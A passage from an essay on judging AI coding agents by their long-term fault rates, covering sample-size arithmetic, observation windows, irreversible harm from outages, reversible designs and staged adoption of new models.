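A single incident can justify a repair or a new test, but to replace one agent with another because it makes fewer mistakes, a team needs fault rates. Suppose 4.0% of one agent's changes and 2.7% of another's have a known fault after 180 days. These rates are only illustrative, because they are Xia and Miller's figures for lines that bug fixes changed, not for faulty changes. The number of changes needed from each agent is

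n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fault rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The result is

7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0263) / 0.013² ≈ 3,000

This assumes that the changes are independent. Changes in the same repository share tests, reviewers and users, so the hundredth change from one project adds less information than the first change from another. With m changes per repository and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of

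1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 changes per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each agent then needs about 8,700 changes, spread over 435 repositories. If both agents work in the same repositories and the team assigns tasks to them at random, some of the differences between repositories cancel out, and a smaller sample may be enough.

If the team stopped after 30 days to save time, and the lags follow the exponential curve with a median of 90 days, only about 1.1% of one agent's changes and 0.74% of the other's would have a known fault by then. Detecting that smaller difference would take about 11,200 independent changes per agent. The table gives the time needed to merge the changes plus the time spent observing the last one.

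| Changes per agent per day | Total time with a 180-day window | Total time with a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 480 days | About 1,150 days |
| 100 | 210 days | About 142 days |
| 500 | 186 days | About 52 days |

A large company can thus get an answer sooner with the shorter 30-day window, but a small team will need longer to complete the comparison. The 30-day result is reliable only if both agents' faults are discovered equally quickly. If they aren't, a larger sample may only make the company more confident in a wrong ranking.

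### Harm that a later fix can't undo

By 9 June, the accounting company can correct the invoice, return any overpayment and apologise. If the agent's code had instead exposed customers' addresses to strangers, the June fix would prevent further leaks but couldn't undo the earlier ones.

The Microsoft outage had both kinds of effect. The company had its email service retry delivery for 48 hours instead of 24, and found no permanently lost business messages. Most delayed emails could therefore still arrive. But British hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained*. Restoring the servers couldn't undo those delays for patients. Govind Rammurthy, head of the security company eScan, similarly says in Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* that the problem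 is irreversibility rather than speed and scale.

A team should rely less on late evidence where mistakes can't be undone. Ordinary review is enough when an agent redesigns a report, because people can print the report again. Before an agent changes code that sends payments or deletes records, the team needs stronger checks and limits on the damage a mistake can do. At Moonwell, a rule that stopped lending whenever a price fell by 99% would have helped more than any later analysis of the commit.

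Teams can also make more mistakes reversible. The invoice program could keep the original amounts and currencies, so that developers can recalculate every affected total in June. It could also keep the old routine for several months, with a switch to turn it back on. But developers would have to keep the old routine working with each new version of the program, and Microsoft's experience suggests that such switches are less useful against an old fault.

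Safeguards can delay a repair. Moonwell's rules required a five-day vote and waiting period before anyone could correct the price. The delay gives people time to object to a bad change, but in February it also held up the correction while losses continued. A separate emergency rule that can only pause lending would have kept most of the protection without the delay.

### Waiting for evidence or using the next model

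Xia and Miller point out that surgical robots need regulatory approval before hospitals can use them, whereas coding agents that write software for hospitals and banks face no comparable test. This is a good argument for caution about letting a new agent write such software before there is long-term evidence about its code. But medical-style approval would be hard to apply to a product that changes every few months, because a model that needs 180 days of observation could be two versions old by the end of them.

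Waiting also leads to more faulty changes if the new model is better. A company that merges 100 agent-written changes a day merges 18,000 in 180 days. If the old model's fault rate is 4.0% and the new one's is 2.7%, waiting 180 days causes 234 more faulty changes. If the rates are reversed, waiting prevents 234. When all faults do equal harm and the new model could be better or worse by a similar amount, waiting makes sense only if the new model is more likely to be worse. When some faults do permanent harm, even a small chance that the new model is worse can justify waiting.

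Repairs involve the same choice, because a known flaw stays open to attackers until it is fixed. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that some recent fixes for flaws found by AI caused system failures themselves. A fix also introduced the defect behind the Microsoft outage. A team that rescans a retired model's code and hurriedly repairs everything it finds could therefore replace some hidden faults with new ones.

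Late faults come to light only in code that people use, so if every company waited for this evidence before using a new model, the evidence would never appear. A company can start by giving the model work whose mistakes are easy to reverse, and keep stricter review rules for everything else. It can relax the rules as the model's own changes get older, or sooner if earlier models from the same developer did well and the new one passes tests built from those models' faults. Under this policy, the new model could redesign the invoice's layout from its first day, but its changes to the totals would still need a second reviewer and a test with two currencies.
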